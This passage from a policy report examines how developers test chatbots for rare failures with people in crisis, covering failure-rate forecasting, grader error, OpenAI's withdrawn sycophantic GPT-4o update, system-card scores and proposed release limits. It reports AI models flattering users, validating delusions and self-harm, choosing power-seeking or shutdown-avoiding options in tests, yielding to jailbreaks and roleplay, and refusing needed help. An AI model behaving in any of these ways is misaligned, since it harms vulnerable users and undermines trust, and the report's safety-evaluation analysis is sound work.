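| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 12.9% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −0.31 | 25.6% | Forecast |

Out of a million messages, the one most likely to get a bad reply would get one about a quarter of the time. A developer who had sampled only one reply to each of the 1,000 test messages would probably have seen no failures.

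The forecast depends heavily on a few messages. If the worst test message had an elicitation probability of 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast for a million messages would be 9%, and if it had 2%, 49%. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes the forecast steadier, but Jones and colleagues warn that their forecasts are sensitive to which messages happen to be in the test set.

Most of their tests covered misuse. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote requests for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, a minority must have been off by far more than 50. A simpler method that fits a bell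 curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the researchers' method.

These experiments mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate without sampling any replies. A bad reply to a person in crisis can take many forms, so the developer would have to sample many replies to each message or use importance sampling. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled repeatedly and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

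### Do the forecasts carry over to benign users?

The nearest evidence in Jones and colleagues' study comes from 100,000 system prompts that told Claude to assist in fields such as sales or medicine, with various personalities. Claude answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was bad, such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average. Developers most need forecasts for questions where that probability stayed below 0.5 in the test set, and for those the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

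The method can work without an attacker. But one model generated all the system prompts in much the same way, and each set of misuse requests concerned a single substance. Ordinary traffic is far more mixed. Suppose one message in 10,000 comes from someone who plans to eat what they are asking about, as the man with bromide poisoning did. A test set of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing no such message, while a day's traffic would contain many. Without one in the test set, the ten highest scores would all come from other kinds of message, and the line fitted to them would not help estimate failures on this kind.

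Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested such estimates on real messages. They took prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They then used test sets of 44 prompts to forecast the highest probability in a larger set. They did this for eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the forecast was too low at some sizes of the larger set. At the set size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the actual highest probability was typically between five and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast, so a developer couldn't choose a safety margin from a model's size.

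A forecast can also be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this happens when the highest scores level off, as they must if the score has an upper limit, and that the forecast is too low when those scores climb faster than the line. A developer who sees only the test set can't easily tell which will happen.

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. They also discourage changes that make the model easier to forecast by making it riskier, and limit how much its ordinary replies change.

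In their illustration, a forecast for Qwen3-0.6B from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). After training, it was within a factor of two (0.3 orders of magnitude). They picked this example because the original error was large. The improvement was much smaller across all 40 sets of prompts kept out of training, where the forecast improved in 33 and the total squared error fell by a factor of 3.2.

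In the first training runs on these prompts, the models collapsed, and most of the replies checked consisted of asterisks. A later version of the training avoided this, and the model still answered normally. However, Qwen3-0.6B is very small, and an offensive first word is a crude stand-in for harm, since a reply that endorses a delusion would probably begin politely. The training also needs many scored examples of each kind of failure the developer wants to forecast, and these are hard to obtain for the rarest crises.

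### When the grader is wrong

All of these methods rely on a grader to decide which replies are bad, and rare failures make its mistakes matter much more. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard relationship:

m = s · r + a · (1 − r)

Here r is the true failure rate, m is the share of replies the grader flags, s is the share of real failures it catches, and a is its false-alarm rate. Suppose the model fails once in 100,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. In 100,000 replies there is one real failure and about 1,000 false alarms, so the measured rate is about 1%, a thousand times the true rate.

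Solving the equation for the true rate gives r = (m − a) / (s − a). But this works only if the developer knows the false-alarm rate, a, very precisely. If people check the grader on 10,000 safe replies and find 100 false alarms, they know the false-alarm rate only to within about 0.2 percentage points, which is 200 times the rate they want to measure.

False alarms remain a serious problem even at higher failure rates. If 0.1% of items break the rules, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026). The paper also warns that a grader's error rates on a convenient sample may not apply to the riskiest material, if that material is harder to judge.

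Stratified sampling reduces the problem. In the crisis group with a 2% failure rate, a grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe replies would report 2.8%, an overestimate the developer can correct reasonably well. Importance sampling can make false alarms distort the estimate more. In the example with 500 samples from the unsafe copy, the 50 harmful replies had a combined weight of 0.05. An ordinary safe reply has a weight of about 1, because the original is about as likely as the copy to write it. If the grader wrongly flagged one such reply, the estimate would rise from one in 10,000 to about one in 500.

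People can remove most false alarms by reading every flagged reply. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a million replies would give them about 10,000 to read, which a large company can afford. But this doesn't recover the failures the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a grader caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in automated agents that handled transactions. If a grader catches a fifth of all failures, detecting none in n replies limits the failure rate to about 15/n, five times the usual 3/n. Measuring the share a grader catches requires human labels, and without that measurement, a report of zero failures puts no limit on the true rate.

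### New situations and changing use

Each method can miss a situation that nobody has thought of. Stratified sampling needs a list of groups, importance sampling starts from messages that someone has chosen, and a line fitted to the highest scores covers only the kinds of message in the test set. Replaying a large random sample of traffic can catch failures that nobody listed, but only those at least as common as OpenAI's limit of one in 200,000 messages.

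People also change how they use a chatbot, often because the chatbot has changed. Jones and colleagues studied larger numbers of messages of the same kind, and hoped that past messages would often resemble future ones. Schwarzer and Niekum tested a shift in a game where the model had to keep a password secret. When the test set contained only the mildest kind of attempt to get the password and the larger set contained the others, the squared error of the forecast rose more than fourfold. They also proved that two sets of scores can look almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount among the most extreme cases. Checking that this month's conversations resemble last month's therefore gives only weak evidence about the worst ones.

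The largest forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered deployments three orders of magnitude larger than the test. A billion messages a day is six orders of magnitude more than a test of 1,000 messages. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for larger deployments than they tested, but they didn't check because generating that many messages would have been too expensive.

### From a bad reply to an injured person

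Even a perfect estimate would count bad replies, and a bad reply doesn't always injure anyone. The expected number of injuries is roughly

N · A · h

where N is the number of messages, A is the average failure rate and h is the chance that a bad reply leads to an injury that would not otherwise have happened. None of these papers estimates h. It is also what OpenAI and the families suing it disagree about.

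The value of h probably varies widely. A user can check a made-up fact about an octopus, but someone who has gone two nights without sleep may be unable to question a reply that calls them invincible. The value also depends on how the bad replies are spread across users. At one per 100,000 messages, a service with a billion messages a day produces 10,000 bad replies a day. If they go to 10,000 different people, most of them may ignore the reply or get a better one the next time they ask. If 100 people get 100 each, as can happen in a long delusional conversation, serious harm seems much more likely, though the average failure rate is the same.

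A company can see from its logs which of these is happening. To learn what happened to users afterwards, it would have to contact them or match its records with those of hospitals and coroners. That would seriously intrude on people who wrote to a chatbot because they didn't want anyone else to know.

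## What must a model pass today before release?

A developer that has measured a failure still has to decide whether to release the model. OpenAI has described one such decision in unusual detail. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

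### The update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

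Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand reported that it "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style.

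OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and had not yet added its research on emotional reliance to the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", although the company also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. So OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against a few people's unease. It went with the metrics and later called this the wrong decision.

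An A/B test is badly suited to catching sycophancy. Users' approval counted in the update's favour, though it could have been a symptom of the fault. A small test also includes few vulnerable people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a test with 10,000 users would include about 15 such people in a week, and their reactions would barely change the average.

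The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could react this fast because the new behaviour showed up in everyday conversations. A failure that occurred once in 100,000 messages, or only after a user had confided in the model for weeks, would have been much harder to notice over a weekend.

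OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them well and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before everyone else.

### What OpenAI added in October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard tests for future models, along with mental health emergencies that do not involve suicide, such as psychosis or mania. It already had tests for suicide and self-harm.

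OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model, from 15 August and 3 October. Another language model checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policies, and the table gives the share of replies that do not.

| Test | August version | October version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health emergencies | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
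| Self-harm, user expresses intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, user asks for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3% | 70.6% |
| Jailbreaks, range over four topics | 92.6% to 96.7% | 95.7% to 98.1% |

The August version resisted over 92% of the jailbreaks in every topic but gave an acceptable reply in barely a quarter of the mental health conversations. The two scores aren't equally hard to get, because OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A low first score was almost guaranteed, and OpenAI warns again that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Still, the good jailbreak results had given no sign of the problem. The new tests did not exist when OpenAI released the August version, so they could not have prevented its release.

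The same selection makes the improvement look bigger than it was in real use. OpenAI published three estimates of how much the update reduced bad replies. The first column below comes from its scores on over 1,000 difficult conversations for each subject, where the share of bad replies about mental health, for example, fell from 73% to 8%.

| Subject | Reduction on the difficult test | Reduction in real traffic | Reduction judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
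| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 80% | 42% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |

The test showed a larger reduction than real traffic did for the two new subjects, and roughly the same reduction for suicide and self-harm. The larger reduction in the test may have occurred because OpenAI developed the new tests and the new training together, so the model improved most on the kinds of conversation in the tests. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5, so the smaller numbers in the clinicians' column don't contradict the rest.

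OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations, but its 2026 results for safety summaries imply a much higher failure rate. Both results can be correct because the tests differ. Still, a reader who saw only the first might have thought the problem with long conversations was almost solved.

In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, thezvi has since found no improvement on these tests for mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. thezvi also objects that the tests measure only whether a reply broke the rules, not whether it helped the person, so a curt refusal with a helpline number could pass.

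### Anthropic's scores from June to September 2026

Anthropic tests models in whole simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its policy experts describe the simulated user's personality, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes the user's messages. The model succeeds only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation.

In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for general use, gave a harmless reply to 99.34% of single messages that suggested a risk and refused none of the harmless requests. It responded appropriately in 58% of whole conversations (±14 points), and in 96% (±6 points) with the system prompt that Anthropic uses on claude.ai, its chat site.

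The table shows these figures alongside those of other recent models. The Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 results come from Anthropic's July card for Opus 5, which describes the same method, and the Fable 5.1 results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September.

| Model | Without a system prompt | On claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
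| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

Without a system prompt, none of the newer models did better than Sonnet 4.6, the oldest one in the table, but on claude.ai all of them did.

The margins are wide because the samples are small. If they are ordinary 95% margins, the 58% comes from about 48 conversations (0.58 × 0.42 × (1.96 / 0.14)²). In its election tests, Anthropic runs each scenario ten times. If it did the same here, the 48 conversations would cover only about five scenarios, and the real uncertainty would be larger than the margins.

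Anthropic described the June result as a regression from Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that scored 70%. With samples this small, a 12-point drop could be chance, but the company's experts also read the conversations and judged the new model slightly weaker overall, which makes a real decline more likely. The new model more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker, although research has not shown that these reduce the urge. It was also more likely to introduce a diagnosis that the user had not mentioned, such as depression. Like the earlier model, it sometimes agreed that self-harm is an effective way of coping, or that avoiding professional help made sense. But it responded better to people who felt trapped, because it acknowledged the feeling without agreeing that nothing would ever change.

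Anthropic updated the claude.ai system prompt to counter these faults and released the model. With the new instructions, the model suggested substitutes and offered diagnoses less often. The instructions had less effect on replies that treated self-harm as an effective way of coping, and Anthropic said it would consider addressing that in training. In September, a milder form of the same fault was still the main weakness of Fable 5.1, which tended to acknowledge that self-harm can bring relief, though always in replies that discouraged it. The newer model improved in other ways, and more often asked people directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts.

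The scores are hard to compare over time because Anthropic keeps revising the tests. Fable 5 is listed at 96% on claude.ai in the June card and 100% in the September card. Mythos Preview's score changed the most. *Section 8*, a reader's notes on that model's own system card, lists it at 94% on suicide and self-harm conversations, while the June card lists it at 70%. If the notes are accurate, a rule requiring a score of at least 80% would have passed Mythos Preview on one version of the test and failed it on the next.

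Other situations from earlier sections get less attention. Anthropic's single-message tests cover seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian), and the cards combine them into one score. None is among the low-resource languages in which researchers found the largest gaps. The cards give no score for whole conversations about eating disorders, but the experts reviewed some. They found that when people described restricting their food, Fable 5.1 still tended to calculate figures such as calories, usually to persuade them to eat more.

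### Products that other companies build on the model

Other companies can build their own apps on Claude through Anthropic's API, which lets their software send messages to the model. They don't get the claude.ai system prompt unless they copy it, so they start closer to the 58% than to the 96%. Neither number describes a company's finished product, because the company will write its own instructions.

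A start-up might build a companion app with the instruction "You are Luna, a cheerful friend who never judges". Anthropic would not have tested Claude as Luna with a user in crisis, and the instruction could easily make Claude's response worse. Months of affectionate chat with Luna would also look a lot like roleplay. In July Anthropic found Opus 5 more willing to produce content it might otherwise decline when a request looked like fiction or roleplay, and in September it noted a similar weakness in Fable 5.1.

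Anthropic encourages these companies to add safeguards comparable to its own where users may be in distress, and its usage policy requires additional safeguards from customers who serve minors. Anthropic also publishes the claude.ai instructions, for example in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), so developers can read and adapt them.

Anthropic changes its instructions to suit each model's weaknesses, so a company that copies them once and keeps them after switching to a new model may get faults that they do not cover. For Opus 5, Anthropic told the model to avoid naming suicide methods and to keep its replies short, since its long answers could overwhelm someone who was struggling. For Fable 5.1, it added a warning against describing self-harm as effective, even when the user says it is.

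The US National Eating Disorders Association, for example, has discontinued its helpline, and Anthropic's system prompt on claude.ai directs Claude to another one. In the June card, the company notes that the model may still recommend the closed line when other companies use it without that prompt. A person with an eating disorder could therefore get the closed line's number from a diet app that runs on the same model.

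### Would a bad score have stopped the release?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a minimum score for conversations with people in distress. OpenAI released its October model with scores of 70.6% on threatening harassment and 92.5% on extremism, the latter down from 93.3% for the previous version. Anthropic released Fable 5 after recording a regression on suicide and self-harm. If either company has an unpublished minimum, these results were above it.

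One reason not to set a fixed passing score is that the tests are difficult by design and scores change whenever the company revises the tests. Another is that a score would not have captured the testers' unease about GPT-4o. OpenAI's May 2025 promise therefore depends on judgement, and outsiders can't tell from a published score how the company used that judgement.

The companies have formal thresholds for other dangers. OpenAI checks whether its most advanced models could cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, has a threshold called CB-1 for models that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. A stricter threshold, CB-2, covers new weapons. According to Anthropic (2026), the process for the June models is that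 specialists document their findings and a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination.

Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release either. Anthropic treated both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities and released them with classifiers that block dangerous requests about biology. But crossing the threshold has a defined consequence, unlike a score of 58% on suicide and self-harm.

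One of Anthropic's thresholds seems closer to the harms in this report. Its compliance framework has two levels for harmful manipulation, and the higher one mentions building relationships, exploiting trust and changing someone's beliefs over a long time without their noticing. Some people who became delusional while using a chatbot describe something similar. However, the threshold concerns a model that runs an influence campaign for a malicious operator, and the test gives the model fake social media accounts to manage. A version of Fable 5.1 trained without the usual refusals scored within the range for the higher level. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the people being influenced were simulated, and released Fable 5.1.

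Access to Fable 5 stopped for a time for an unrelated reason. Anthropic suspended it on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page from the software company Bike4Mind.

### Laws, codes and demands

Anthropic's compliance framework is meant to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, among other rules. The Act and the code both concern very large harms. Two other US state laws deal directly with chatbots and suicide. The table also includes a letter that dozens of state attorneys general sent to AI companies in December 2025.

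| Rule or demand | What it asks for | Testing before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | A published protocol for suicidal users, and yearly reports from July 2027 | Not required |
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | A protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help, and reminders that the chatbot is not human | Not required |
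| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, and a report with each new model | Developers report their assessments of catastrophic risks |
| EU code of practice, published in July 2025 | Risk assessment for the most advanced models | Required for systemic risks |
| Attorneys general's letter, December 2025 | Outside audits, incident reports and notices to affected users | Demanded for sycophantic and delusional replies, but not binding |

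SB 243 applies to companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over many interactions. The definition excludes customer service bots, among others, but could well cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT, since people use it for company. Operators may only offer a companion chatbot if they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring people at risk to a crisis service. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

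The yearly reports under SB 243 must include how often the operator referred someone to a crisis service. That number is a poor measure of how often the chatbot failed. Under this law, the referrals that OpenAI cited in its defence in the Raine case would count as following the protocol. An operator could report a low number because its detector misses most people in danger or because few of its users are in danger.

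People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for damages. New York's attorney general enforces that state's law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Either threat might lead a company to test its protocol before release, although neither law requires it to.

The Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, each in a separate conversation, the total would exceed the threshold for deaths, but it would come from 60 incidents. The incident must also involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as expert help with a weapon or a cyberattack without human oversight, and a bad reply to a person in crisis does not obviously fit.

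The EU code comes closest to setting a pass mark. A developer that signs it must decide in advance what level of each systemic risk is acceptable, test the model against that level, and hold back or restrict the model if the risk is too high. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. A model that agrees with one frightened man about his neighbours doesn't easily fit that definition. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, so a developer could add widespread harm to vulnerable users to its list.

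The attorneys general asked companies to check models for harmful sycophantic and delusional replies before offering them to the public, which is much closer to the tests in this report. They also wanted outside researchers to be able to examine models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. Their letter isn't binding, but they can sue under existing consumer protection laws.

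### An industry benchmark with vulnerable users

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems, has tried to build a common safety test. Version 0.5, from April 2024, contained 43,090 test items for one situation, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. It distinguished typical, malicious and vulnerable users, so a tester could in principle calculate a failure rate for each type and see which was highest.

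The consortium released version 1.0 in December 2024 as AILuminate. It has 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including suicide and self-harm. The consortium keeps half the prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. A system gets one overall grade and one for each hazard, but none for each type of user. Most grades depend on how its share of bad replies compares with that of a set of reference models, so "Good" means about as safe as those models. The top grade, "Excellent", requires fewer than 0.1% bad replies.

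AILuminate uses single-message prompts, so a model could do well on it and still be weak in long conversations. Fable 5, for example, gave a harmless reply to over 99% of Anthropic's single messages about suicide and self-harm but failed four in ten of the whole conversations.

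## Should release standards limit harm to ordinary users separately from attacks?

OpenAI and Anthropic have formal thresholds for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, but neither publishes a minimum score for conversations with people in distress. A separate limit on harm to ordinary users would set such a minimum, so a company could not release a model that failed these users too often, even if it resisted attackers well.

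### How the two risks grow

Harm to ordinary users grows with the number of people in a risky situation, while harm from attackers grows with the effort they put in. Suppose a model replies badly to a certain message one time in 1,000. If 3,000 people in crisis each send it once, about three of them get a bad reply. An attacker who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one bad reply, which may be all the attacker needs.

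Attackers can also share what works. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful requests. Researchers have found them even in the most advanced models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, other attackers can use it with hardly any effort.

Angell and colleagues argue that in ordinary use, with enough messages, even a one-in-a-million failure will happen every day without anyone trying to cause it. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its own tests and presents its replays of past conversations as a complement to attack tests.

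Attacks and harm to ordinary users also need different remedies. A company can close an attacker's account or block a known jailbreak, but neither measure helps a frightened person who gets a bad reply to a sincere question.

### Why one score does not predict the other

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) call ordinary safety and resistance to attack "related but separate system properties". They sent 264 prompts to eight open models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The average share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to the rewritten prompts than to the plain ones.

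One possible explanation is that these models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside it is harmless. Such a model would do very well on an attack test but could still turn away a benign user who writes in an odd format or starts a roleplay. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) also found that adding jailbreaks substantially changed the models' safety rankings. Llama models that had looked safe failed at least several times as often, while Claude models in some cases failed less often.

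This evidence is indirect because both studies mainly compare plain harmful requests with disguised ones. Of the 11 hazards Maple and colleagues tested, only one, suicide and self-harm, mainly endangers the person asking.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a child safety benchmark, provides a closer comparison. It has 500 prompts in 12 categories. In four categories, the user is a child who may come to harm, for example by relying on the chatbot as a therapist. In the other eight, someone is trying to get the model to help harm a child, often using a cover story. Three language models judged the replies, and the researchers ran the test three times.

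| Model | Overall failure rate | Where the failures were concentrated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.3% | Chatbot as therapist (26%), emotional dependence (17%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.0% | Technical requests with a respectable cover story |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | Treating the AI as a person (56%), online grooming (47%), emotional dependence (44%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.9% | Playing along with children's attachment to the AI |
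| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33.1% | Relationships with the AI and mental health |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.0% | Many categories of people trying to harm children |

Fable 5 almost never failed in several categories with malicious users, and most of its remaining failures involved vulnerable children. Opus 4.6 had the opposite pattern. It dealt well with children who had become attached to it, but it wrote a program that estimates people's ages from photographs for a user who claimed to be protecting a younger sister. Both are Anthropic models with low overall failure rates, so a parent could not tell from the overall rate which children were at risk.

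The category figures for Fable 5 are rough. A rate of 2.3% means about 12 failures in 500 prompts. If the five categories where it did worst were the same size, each could have had only about 17 prompts, and the 26% would represent four or five prompts. Fable 5's failures were also fairly mild, and none scored 4 or more on a five-point risk scale.

Claude Opus 4.6 had 70% of the weight in the judges' combined score, which may have favoured Claude models. Such a bias would affect comparisons between companies more than the comparison between two Claude models. The benchmark also contains only single English messages written by language models, though a clinical psychologist rated 73% of the prompts they reviewed as very realistic.

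OpenAI's own tests point the same way, since the August 2025 version of GPT-5 did far better on jailbreaks than on mental health emergencies.

### A limit that developers could meet

Nobody has built a model that withstands every attack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. If a release standard demanded complete resistance, a regulator would have to ban every current model or ignore the standard. Developers are working out how to rank attacks. Anthropic has proposed a shared framework for judging jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and invites researchers to report new jailbreaks.

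A limit for benign users looks more achievable because some failure rates have fallen sharply. In DelusionEval, for example, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o, though it still often failed to discourage self-harm. A developer could plausibly meet a low limit on the failure rate, but not a limit of zero.

Without a separate limit, a developer can also offset an increase in one danger with a decrease in another. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle from established risk management that allows a system to be worse in one respect if it is at least as much better in another. Under this principle, a model that became much harder to jailbreak but slightly worse at responding to suicidal users could pass. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. A separate limit settles that question for harm to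 ordinary users, because no improvement elsewhere could make up for exceeding it.

### Benign users who write like attackers

People in crisis sometimes disguise their requests as attackers do. In one prompt from Krishna-Kumar and colleagues, a child writes at 3 a.m. about suicidal thoughts and says the request is for an assignment. The dispute over whether Adam Raine "misused" ChatGPT shows that even a court may find it hard to decide whether a real person was an ordinary user or an attacker.

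A message's wording can't show whether it came from an attacker or an ordinary user. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording can make a harmful reply thousands of times as likely, so an attacker searching for a weakness and a person who happens to choose different words could send the same message.

A tester doesn't have to guess the user's intentions. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues told their judges to ignore any claim that a request was for fiction, research or someone's protection and to consider only what the reply made possible. A standard could do the same for replies that might hurt the user, and when the user's intent is unclear, count the conversation in both the test for benign users and the test for attackers. Under such a standard, the model may also refuse a novelist who really is writing a novel. Doubtful cases make the counts less exact, but they are no reason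 to go without a limit on harm to benign users.

### Groups that nobody listed

A cap on the failure rate in the worst-affected group protects only the groups that someone has listed. If the list leaves out people with epilepsy who ask about reducing their medication, the model can fail all of them and still meet the standard.

Developers can build part of the list from their own data. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe signs of vulnerability in 31,222 of 1.5 million Claude conversations, about 2%, and sorted them into 562 clusters. The users described domestic violence, complete isolation, being unable to eat or sleep, and other crises, often several at once. A company could turn the larger clusters into test groups without having to think of them beforehand.

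But the clusters can contain only conversations that the classifier recognised as involving vulnerability, and a man who asks what can replace chloride gives no sign of being vulnerable. A cap on harm to listed groups therefore also needs a duty to look for new groups.

### What a test can't rule out

No test of limited size can show how bad a model's worst reply will be, because the messages that lead to the worst replies may be too rare to appear in the test but still reach a large service every day.

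No developer could prove that it had met a standard promising a realistic worst case, but a standard could still limit the rate of serious failures. Other industries set such limits without claiming that accidents are impossible. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of flight. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

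Those industries set their limits for a specific use and know much more about how their systems fail. A chatbot has no fixed use, so any estimate of its failure rate is less certain. That is a reason for a generous safety margin, which the EU code of practice already requires for systemic risks.

### When caution withholds help

A limit on harmful replies could encourage developers to make models that say as little as possible. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues tested a program that answered every prompt with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request." Their judges accepted 99.9% of its replies, a higher share than for any real model.

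A child wrote to Fable 5 at 3 a.m. after waiting too long on a crisis line. Fable 5 recognised the danger but gave a long guide to coping with suicidal urges, and the judges marked this as a failure because the model was standing in for professional help. A developer that trained the model to pass might remove the coping advice. That reply could be worse for the child, who would then have neither the crisis line nor the advice.

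The tone of a refusal can also do harm. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that about 40% of refusals to requests about suicide and self-harm took a negative stance towards the user. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude, and people thinking about suicide or self-harm may already feel ashamed.

The most serious objection considered here is that meeting a limit could itself cause injuries. Suppose a stricter model cuts harmful replies in crisis conversations from 2% to 1% but makes another 10% of replies useless. The change is worthwhile only if a harmful reply does more than ten times as much damage as a useless one, and nobody has measured either. A standard can reduce the problem by counting replies that fail to give needed help as failures, and by also limiting refusals of safe requests. Clinicians would still have to decide what help a person needed, and they often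 disagree.

### Would a robust model make the limit unnecessary?

If no input could make a model fail seriously, ordinary users would be safe too, and a separate limit on harm to them would be redundant.

Real attack tests are narrower and mostly count forbidden content, such as instructions for a weapon. The 11 hazards in the jailbreak benchmark by Maple and colleagues do not include agreeing with a delusion, encouraging dependence or giving bad medical advice. A model could therefore get a perfect score and still fail benign users in all these ways. The objection is correct about an ideal model, but it does not justify dropping the limit for any model developers can currently build and test.

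### Three forms of limit

A cap on the worst-group rate would require the model's failure rate to stay below some level in every listed group, for example 2% of conversations with people who are suicidal. The same cap would apply whatever the size of the company or the group. It would not protect groups missing from the list, and companies might be tempted to combine a group that the model serves badly with one that it serves well, so a regulator would have to define the groups.

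A cap on expected serious failures per week comes closer to the harm the public experiences. If a service handles a billion messages a day and 0.05% of them come from people with suicidal thoughts, a cap of 1,000 bad replies a week to them would allow the model to fail on only one in 3,500 of their messages. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 10,500 tests without a failure to show that the model meets this limit.

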